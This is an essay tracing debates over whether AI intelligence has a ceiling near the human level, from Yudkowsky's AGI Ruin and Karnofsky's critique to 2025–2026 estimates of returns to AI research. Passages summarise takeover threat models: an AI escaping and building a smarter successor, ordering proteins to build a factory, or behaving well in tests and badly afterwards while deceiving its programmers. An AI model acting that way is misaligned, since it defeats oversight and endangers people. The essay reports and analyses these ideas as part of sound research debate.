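The first numbered point in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, is that "AGI will not be upper-bounded by human ability or human learning speed". His evidence was AlphaZero, which surpassed everything people knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself, even though it had no human games to learn from.

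He allowed that there are theoretical limits to learning, but said they "seem very high". For example, one bit of new information can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Since 2^20 is slightly more than a million, an ideal learner could pick the right one of a million equally likely hypotheses with 20 bits of evidence, far less than people usually need.

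AlphaZero shows that the human level is not a natural stopping point in a game whose rules a computer can simulate exactly. The 20-bit example shows how little data an ideal learner needs, but a learner may still have to wait years for an experiment to produce that data. Neither example shows how far ability can rise in medicine or politics.

Yudkowsky also answered an old objection from the theory of computation. His scenario still relied on proteins ordered over the internet, this time to form a tiny factory. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without a planet-sized computer. He noted that this objection had become rarer since AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 answers the objection as he reported it, but it learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and predicting a protein's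 shape is much easier than designing proteins that assemble a working factory.

The central argument of *AGI Ruin* is that alignment must work on the "first critical try". Researchers can learn from the failures of weak systems, but once a system is intelligent enough to kill everyone, a failure leaves nobody to try again. Yudkowsky thought people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, as they have solved other hard scientific problems. But he expected that once the leading project could destroy the world, five others would be able to within two years.

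He also argued that safe tests would not reveal the most important problems, because an AI too weak to deceive its programmers will not try. A method that works on weak systems may therefore fail on strong ones. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a shorter companion list, likewise begins with the claim that machines able to do science will probably far outperform people immediately or very quickly.

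If the ceiling were slightly above the human level, the first critical try would be much less frightening. Human experts have not managed to build a general molecular assembler, so a slightly better mind might not either. If an AI couldn't kill everyone at once, people would be left alive to learn from its failure. A ceiling that low would also rule out his suggestion that an AI might escape and then build something far more intelligent than itself.

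Even with a nearby ceiling on useful intelligence, an AI could break into computers, because people already do. Ten thousand copies of an excellent hacker, each working ten times as fast as a person, could do 274 years of one hacker's work in a day if the work can be divided. An AI also doesn't need superhuman intelligence to behave well during tests and badly afterwards, since human employees and spies have done it. The parts of *AGI Ruin* about training and deception therefore depend much less on the assumption of no nearby ceiling than the predictions of sudden extinction do.

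### What Karnofsky objected to

The best-known outside criticism of the Singularity Institute hardly relied on the idea of a ceiling on useful intelligence. Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and many people had asked him to evaluate the institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend it and made three main objections.

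Karnofsky first argued that even a carefully designed Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, so he put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the institute had a formal argument that its AI was safe and a hundred of the world's most qualified people had checked it. He quoted Dai's comparison with cryptography, where researchers still find errors in security proofs, or in their definitions of security, after decades of practice.

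Karnofsky also thought the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the best one to the driver, who decides whether to take it. An agent would calculate the best route and then drive it. He argued that a very intelligent AI could work as a tool, with no goals of its own and no reason to deceive anyone, and could help people study the safety of agents.

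His last objection was that the institute expected a sudden jump to general intelligence. He argued that more specialised programs might first change the world so much that any theory of Friendliness worked out in advance would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

Karnofsky mentioned in passing that it was unclear whether such an AI would be as powerful as the institute believed. He also noted that people are vastly more intelligent than mosquitoes and would like to eliminate them in many places, but haven't managed to. Yet he did not rely on these doubts. He wrote that people had already discussed them a fair amount, and that he would have found the institute's case strong if they had been the only objections.

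This is good evidence of how far the assumption had spread by 2012. A critic who thought the institute was probably useless or harmful still considered very powerful machines likely enough to justify investment. He rejected the argument that enormous stakes can make up for a tiny probability, so his case did not depend on it, and he pointed out that leading figures at the institute rejected it too.

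His first objection even depends on a high ceiling. An AI limited to slightly more than human ability could not reshape the world however it liked, so a mistake in its goals would be less likely to cause a disaster. The distinction between tools and agents would matter at any level of intelligence. But companies have since built agents as well as tools, so the availability of a safer design has not led everyone to choose it.

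Muehlhauser, who read a draft, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered in clear writing.

### Where the ideas came from

There is strong evidence that the mailing lists influenced alignment research, though much of it concerns personal contact. Dai noticed in March 2010 that the same names kept appearing. He had cited three authors when he founded the everything-list. One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, had just joined the Singularity Institute's advisory board. Bostrom was already on it, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had spoken at the Singularity Summit in 2009. Several people at the institute had followed the everything-list for years and had invited Dai to a workshop on decision theory. Bostrom's institute at Oxford sponsored LessWrong, and Dai wrote that Yudkowsky effectively "owned" the site.

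Citations show that some members learned from one another, which shared membership alone can't establish. According to the wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, which is hostile to its subject, Bostrom thanked Yudkowsky in the acknowledgements of *Superintelligence* and quoted him in the text. Bostrom also adopted his suggestion that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds. This is another form of the assumption of no nearby ceiling, because if all human ability spans only a small part of the scale, there is probably much more room above it.

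Bostrom could also have influenced Yudkowsky. He described his park benches two years before Yudkowsky began to plan for an AI without moral insight, and Hanson had published their comments side by side. But Yudkowsky's essay on the change does not mention Bostrom, so the order of events only suggests an influence.

The institute's funding is weaker evidence. *The Plan to Singularity* had counted on Silicon Valley millionaires, and by 2012 the institute's supporters included the investor Peter Thiel, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. But Karnofsky found no statement by Thiel or Kurzweil endorsing the institute's specific views. From their talks, he thought they disagreed with some of those views and might be donating to encourage ambitious technology in general. The institute was also small, with a budget of $541,080 in 2009.

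Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of Karnofsky's work at GiveWell, later became a major funder of the field. Its website hosts a copy of Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about AI risk. In 2023 the foundation offered prizes for essays on how soon general AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. In doing so it treated these questions as open, but it also made them important to many people's careers.

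The main ideas are older than the lists. When Good described the intelligence explosion, he also raised the problem of control by requiring that the machine be docile. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who start a machine they can't effectively interfere with had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want, because machines act quickly and their actions can be irrevocable. Both can be true of a machine no more intelligent than a person, so Wiener reached much the same conclusion, that safety must be ensured in advance, without assuming anything about a ceiling.

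Academic AI researchers had similar worries. According to a history on LessWrong, Marvin Minsky worried in 1984 that people would find it hard to make an AI do what they want because they have difficulty expressing their true desires. According to the same history, Moravec accepted AI as a danger that society should probably face in order to deal with other threats. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 1999. Minsky was also a notable member of the Extropians list, so the academic and online traditions overlapped.

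Muehlhauser, who was sympathetic to the field, concluded in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that the ideas had not appeared all at once in a few minds. But a companion post gave Yudkowsky his own section, and readers objected. One commenter laughed aloud at the heading and thought it premature to place Yudkowsky in "the pantheon of history", especially when outsiders already accused the community of worshipping him.

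More recent critics focus on the community itself. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), trace the pursuit of general AI to a group of overlapping movements that includes Extropianism and effective altruism, and trace those movements to eugenics. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), describe overlapping communities that sustain one another through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. These accounts help explain who spread an idea and why it lasted, but they cannot show whether intelligence has a nearby ceiling, because a close-knit group with unusual motives may still be right about it.

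List members' own contribution was to combine Good's idea of an intelligence explosion with Wiener's warning, work out what an AI's designers would have to do, and set up an organisation to do it.

### Whether the doubters left

Objections to the assumption became less common in the places where alignment research developed. This could happen without anyone changing their mind. For example, a mailing list might start with 50 members who doubt the assumption and 50 who accept it. If 20% of the doubters and 5% of the others leave each year, and nobody joins, doubters will make up about 30% of the list after five years and 15% after ten.

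There is good reason to suspect something like this. The Extropian and Singularitarian lists had both discouraged debate about their basic assumptions. Dai observed that people interested in the everything-list tended to be interested in the Singularity too, which suggests that people selected themselves even without such rules. Karnofsky thought the institute was "too selective" and looked for people who shared its preconceptions, both when hiring and when deciding whose criticism to take seriously. He also thought its members were too ready to blame disagreement on other people's inferior rationality.

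Selection seems to have made some doubts rarer, but they were still welcome. MIRI published a debate between Yudkowsky and its main opponent, Hanson, who was also a research associate at Bostrom's institute at the time. Karnofsky posted his criticism only on LessWrong, because he thought everyone who would be interested would see it there. Two years later, a member of the *Superintelligence 6* discussion still called the case for a fast takeoff weak.

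The loss of doubters also explains the decline of some objections better than others. Once AI had beaten the best Go players, people had reason to stop arguing that it never would, regardless of who belonged to the list. No comparable event settled how quickly improvements get harder, so the loss of doubters would matter more in that debate. To measure the effect, a historian would have to follow individual members through the archives and count how many doubters left and how many changed their minds.

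The design argument of 2001 is another possible explanation, and it would apply even if every doubter had stayed. A researcher trying to make an AI safe at any level of intelligence does not need to know where the ceiling is. Someone who thought there was a 70% chance of a ceiling near the human level could reasonably spend a career preparing for the possibility that there wasn't one, and would have little reason to keep bringing up their doubts at work.

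## Alignment researchers reopen the question of returns, 2015 to 2026

Alignment researchers kept returning to Hanson's question of how quickly improvements get harder to make because they needed to know how urgent their work was. After 2015, AI systems were improving fast enough for researchers to debate their progress, and within a decade some researchers were using data to estimate the answer to Hanson's question.

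### What each side learned from AlphaGo

In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a professional Go player, and the following March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best, four games to one. During the match, Yudkowsky (2016) suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that a game against a superhuman player might look evenly matched to human experts until the machine won. He then added a note acknowledging that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game had undermined at least part of what he wrote.

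Eliezer Yudkowsky told his Facebook readers that progress in Go had confirmed his predictions from his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. Hanson responded in *How Different AGI Software?* on Overcoming Bias. He agreed that a small, secretive team can sometimes find one innovation that greatly improves its product, but he still thought that most of the value comes from many small ones.

DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, gave Yudkowsky a better case in October 2017. The original AlphaGo was trained on expert games and used separate neural networks to suggest moves and to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used one network for both, trained without human games, and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself.

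In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence against Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content. The program had improved after DeepMind discarded centuries of human Go knowledge. DeepMind had also built it alone, with a simple design, rather than buying components from a large market of AI companies. And in about two years, machines had gone from posing no threat to professionals to playing far better than them, although no program had redesigned itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against such rapid progress.

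Hanson replied that programmers had long had simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. A system that could overtake the rest of the world, he argued, would have to do well across the whole range of economic tasks, and programmers usually handle that much variety by combining many tools in complicated ways. He thought the complexity of the broadest existing systems would be better evidence than one program that played Go.

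Language models later matched part of what each man had expected. They handle a very wide range of tasks with a fairly simple architecture, which favours Yudkowsky's view. But they got much of their ability from text that people had written, so accumulated human knowledge did matter. Rivals have also stayed close behind the leaders. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

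AlphaGo Zero is poor evidence about diminishing returns, though. People designed its training method, and the program never tried to design a better one.

### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Hanson had expected the first advanced machines to be copies of human brains, but this looked less likely as machine learning improved. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, had become the leading defender of a gradual takeoff.

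Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely capable one. The worse version would already transform the economy and the balance of military power. The first superintelligence would therefore appear in a world that AI had been changing for years, and it would have less of an advantage there than it would have today.

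A "gradual" takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards. Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, close to its recent rate, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Christiano argued, under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress", that weaker AI systems would speed everything up before the strongest ones arrived.

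Yudkowsky had often cited the step from chimpanzees to humans as an example of a small change in brains with enormous effects. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so large, easy gains were available once it began to favour the relevant abilities. He argued that AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can, so they would probably leave fewer such gains for one project to find suddenly.

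Christiano's argument is a good reply where companies can measure and sell partial success. It is less helpful for thresholds like the one in Fermi's uranium pile, where a slightly worse pile existed minutes before the one that sustained a chain reaction. It does not settle whether AI research has such a threshold.

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the post at length in writing in September 2021, and neither persuaded the other. By December 2026 the economy had not doubled within four years or within one year, so nobody could yet test Christiano's prediction. The prediction could fail if companies automate AI research while most other businesses are still adopting AI slowly.

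### A number for the difficulty

Economists had meanwhile developed a way to measure how quickly research gets harder. Charles Jones published the basic model in 1995, and in 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used it to estimate the returns to research effort, or r.

Eth and Davidson applied r to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation. They defined r as the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the work ever done on the problem. Software means everything except the hardware, including algorithms, training methods and data, and its efficiency doubles when the same computers can do twice as much of the same work.

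Suppose AI systems take over all the research and the number of computers stays fixed. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress will then accelerate if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slow down if it takes more.

One doubling of software takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, so the work needed for each software doubling is 2^(1/r) times the work needed for the one before. Twice as many researchers are doing it, so the time needed changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1). This factor is below one when r is above one. If the first doubling takes a month and r stays constant, the results are:

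| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for software to improve a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 85 years |
| 0.83 | 15% longer | 21 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | Under 3 months |

*Why AI may not foom* had identified the same threshold by 2012. The advantage of r is that researchers can estimate it from history while people are still doing the work.

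Progress can slow without reaching a ceiling, as with the engineer who keeps getting 1% smarter. With r at 0.83, the software still improves a thousandfold in less than two years. Progress reaches a ceiling only if r falls to zero, when further research no longer helps at all.

When r is above one, the formula implies that software becomes infinitely good in a finite time, which is impossible. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traced part of the problem to the time each cycle of improvement takes. If each generation of AI takes three months to train, there can be only four a year, and ability stays finite however much each one improves. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but ability could become infinite in a finite time only if the time per generation shrank towards zero.

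Eth and Davidson thought AI researchers might shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into eight months. If each takes 90% as long, they will fit into 20 months. But an efficiency gain used to shorten the next run can't also be used to improve the next model, so shorter runs bring smaller improvements.

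### Hanson's chips, measured

Hanson's main evidence had been that computers improved at a steady rate even though their designers had more and more help. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that r for hardware is about 7, meaning that the cost of computing halved about seven times each time cumulative spending on semiconductor research doubled. For graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, the estimate was about 5.

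A steady rate of improvement is compatible with such a high r. Suppose research effort doubles every 14 years and computers double in performance every two. The problem gets harder as fast as the effort grows, so the pace stays steady, as Hanson observed. Now suppose computers do all the research and are the only thing it needs. Effort then doubles every two years instead of every 14, and the growing difficulty no longer cancels out the growth in effort.

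This answers Hanson better than Yudkowsky did in 1998, because it allows for the feedback in the example and explains what limited it. However, the estimate of 7 is probably too high, because it counts gains from larger factories and more experienced workers as gains from research. Chip research also needs expensive equipment, and computer reasoning cannot replace it.

Other historical cases suggest the opposite. Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole. At that value, if the first doubling took a month, a thousandfold improvement would take about 60,000 years. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky could not agree on which past events resembled self-improving AI. Putting numbers on the precedents did not settle that question, so researchers needed estimates for AI itself.

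### Chess engines and language models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found its best data in computer chess. Volunteers keep improving Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and record how much each change raises its playing strength. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above one.

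For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement and the number of people publishing relevant papers. Its central estimates of r were 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems such as 3-SAT. All four estimates were uncertain enough that r could have been below one. Epoch AI gave more weight to chess because the data were better, although chess engines may be less like modern AI than computer vision is.

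Eth and Davidson raised these figures. They thought that improvements after a model's main training might double r, and that new abilities, which efficiency measures don't capture, might double it again. Their best guess for r was between 1 and 4. Both adjustments are rough, and the upper end of the range depends heavily on them.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI then estimated r for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They got 1.89 when they used published papers as the measure of effort. They noted that this measure leaves out some relevant research. For example, the networks behind language models use a technique that came largely from computer vision, but papers on computer vision were not counted.

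Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged Ho and Whitfill's figures for returns in three areas of AI and assumed that software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months. They calculated that if AI did all the research and nothing else limited progress, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

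That calculation depends on more than r. In the Jones model, r is λ/β, where λ measures how much faster progress becomes with more researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, but the acceleration depends on λ − β. Chan and colleagues used λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the rate, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If both numbers were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 31 months.

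### Experiments need computers

In 1998 More argued that even a very fast thinker would have to wait for experiments. The same objection now applies inside AI research, where testing an idea often requires training a model. AI companies acquired far more computers over the years these estimates cover, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from the extra computing power.

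Ho and Whitfill tried to separate the two using OpenAI's growth after November 2022. Spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient to train each year. They estimated that computing power accounts for two thirds of the research input and labour for one third, which gives an r of about 0.96 if both inputs grow.

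If only labour grows, r is much lower. In the simplest model, effective research grows with the cube root of the number of researchers when they have the same computers, so a thousand times as many researchers would do only ten times as much. This cuts every estimate of r to a third. The figure for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all the other central estimates for AI also end up below one.

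The two-thirds share is uncertain because Ho and Whitfill inferred it from how companies divide their spending. If AI researchers can easily make up for a lack of experiments, the cut is too large. If every discovery needs an experiment, an explosion on fixed hardware is impossible whatever the value of r.

Eth and Davidson expected AI researchers to find ways around the shortage. Researchers could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or run a smaller one. OpenAI, for example, had predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. But if researchers use the same efficiency to build a more advanced model, they may need larger experiments to learn anything about it. Allowing for fixed hardware, Eth and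 Davidson lowered their best guess to between 0.5 and 2. They put the chance of an explosion under those conditions at 30% to 60% if society did not intervene.

### More researchers or better ones

Most of these models treat an improvement as an increase in the number of AI researchers. Tadepalli (2026) objected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies some number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A commentator in Hanson's symposium had similarly complained that faster hardware alone would produce very fast insects.

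Tadepalli therefore estimated separate returns for efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already handle, and capability is the share of research tasks it can handle. An explosion requires both returns to be above one. If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability does, a fixed number of computers has to cover more and more tasks.

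For efficiency, Tadepalli divided the growth rate of AI efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) by that of research staff (about 2.4-fold), which gives 1.07 on a logarithmic scale. For capability, he used the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Tadepalli estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people were doing 40% of the work, two doublings would leave them with about 6%. This gave a capability return of 3.45, though he had to assume that longer tasks follow the same pattern as the 96 tasks on which METR had timed people.

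When he varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns were above one in 49% of the simulations. He warned that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The rate of efficiency progress caused more of the uncertainty than everything else combined, because his range for it ran from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. He also left out the computing power needed for experiments, so Ho and Whitfill's objection still applies.

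| What the estimate covers | Source | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Epoch AI | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, with fixed computing power | Ho and Whitfill | 0.63 | 0.36–1.07 |
| AI software, with fixed hardware | Eth and Davidson | None given | 0.5–2 |
| Efficiency of running AI | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

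Only one of these ranges, the first for language models, is entirely above one, and it falls mostly below one after the correction for computing power. The estimates can support both those who expect an intelligence explosion and those who expect diminishing returns to prevent one.

### What the laboratories report

By 2026 AI was doing a substantial part of AI research, so researchers no longer had to rely on chess engines for evidence about the feedback loop. In November METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

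This measures results, but r also depends on the effort behind them. Part of the growth came from larger computers, and by one estimate that Tadepalli used, software accounted for only 46% of it. In his formula, METR's newer figure would raise the capability return from 3.45 to about 4.1 but would not change the efficiency return, which is the one close to the threshold.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, also from November, examines how much research AI can take over. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code that serves models to users. Anthropic has reported a similar trend. According to Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only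 high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

These figures show that the loop is closing, which is an assumption behind r, but they don't show how much harder the next improvement will be. They also make r harder to estimate, because headcount understates a company's effort when its staff have AI assistants. For example, if AI doubled what each researcher could do over a year, total effort would grow nearly fivefold instead of 2.4-fold, and the same progress in efficiency would imply an r of about 0.6 instead of 1.07.

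Google's evidence is the most favourable to Hanson. In October, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* reported that Google DeepMind had seen no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. When a new model scored above the trend, the company credited more computing power and investment.

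About 88% of code changes at Google still needed a person to steer or contribute, so AI may not yet have added enough research effort to show up in the index. Finney had offered the same explanation in 1998 for why computers had not visibly accelerated progress. If AI had already multiplied Google's research effort, however, steady progress would mean that the problems were getting harder just as fast.

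A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International reported the interview under the headline *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. His remark and the earlier report may both be right, since AI could help produce new models sooner without yet changing the long-term trend. An index is better evidence about r than an executive's impression, but it would be slow to show a change that began in the autumn.

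In December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. This suggests that software can improve quickly, as a high r requires. But he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If the algorithms came from experiments that only a company with enormous data centres could run, software could have improved rapidly even if r is low on fixed hardware.

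Chan and colleagues concluded that AI had not yet made research productive enough to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

### Above the human level

METR found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Together with AI's wins at Go and the mathematical results of 2026, this finding refutes the idea that intelligence cannot exceed the human level, at least on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

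The fact that AI systems have passed people does not refute diminishing returns. Suppose r is 0.5, well below the threshold, and an AI needs one more doubling to match a human expert. That doubling takes four times the cumulative effort. If a company's research effort grows 2.4-fold a year, its AI will match the expert in about 19 months and then pass them. If the AI then took over all the research on fixed hardware, each further doubling would take twice as long as the last. The combined effort was enough for AI systems to pass people, but companies were adding staff and computers very quickly at the time, so it remains unclear whether AI could keep up the pace alone.

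Returns must also fall eventually, because a fixed set of computers can run only a finite number of different programs and signals take time to travel through them. Eth and Davidson saw no reason to expect the resulting limit to lie just above the first AI able to automate research, because humans are presumably the first species intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden assumed that software efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before approaching its effective limits.

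There is little evidence that software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient. Eth and Davidson estimated that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while growing to adulthood, and they expected the first AI able to automate research to need many orders of magnitude more to train. But Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If an AI trained with 10^26 operations can do the research, matching the brain's learning efficiency would make software only a hundred times more efficient. The remaining 4 to 14 orders of magnitude would require software that learns more efficiently than the brain, which may be possible.

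Ho and Whitfill thought researchers had got most of what they could from existing data and should run experiments instead. A company could randomly assign its researchers different amounts of computing power, then compare how many useful algorithms they found. This would test the assumption that lowered Ho and Whitfill's estimates the most. Much of the information needed to estimate r is available only inside such companies. Chan and colleagues suggested that governments consider requiring them to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI workers.
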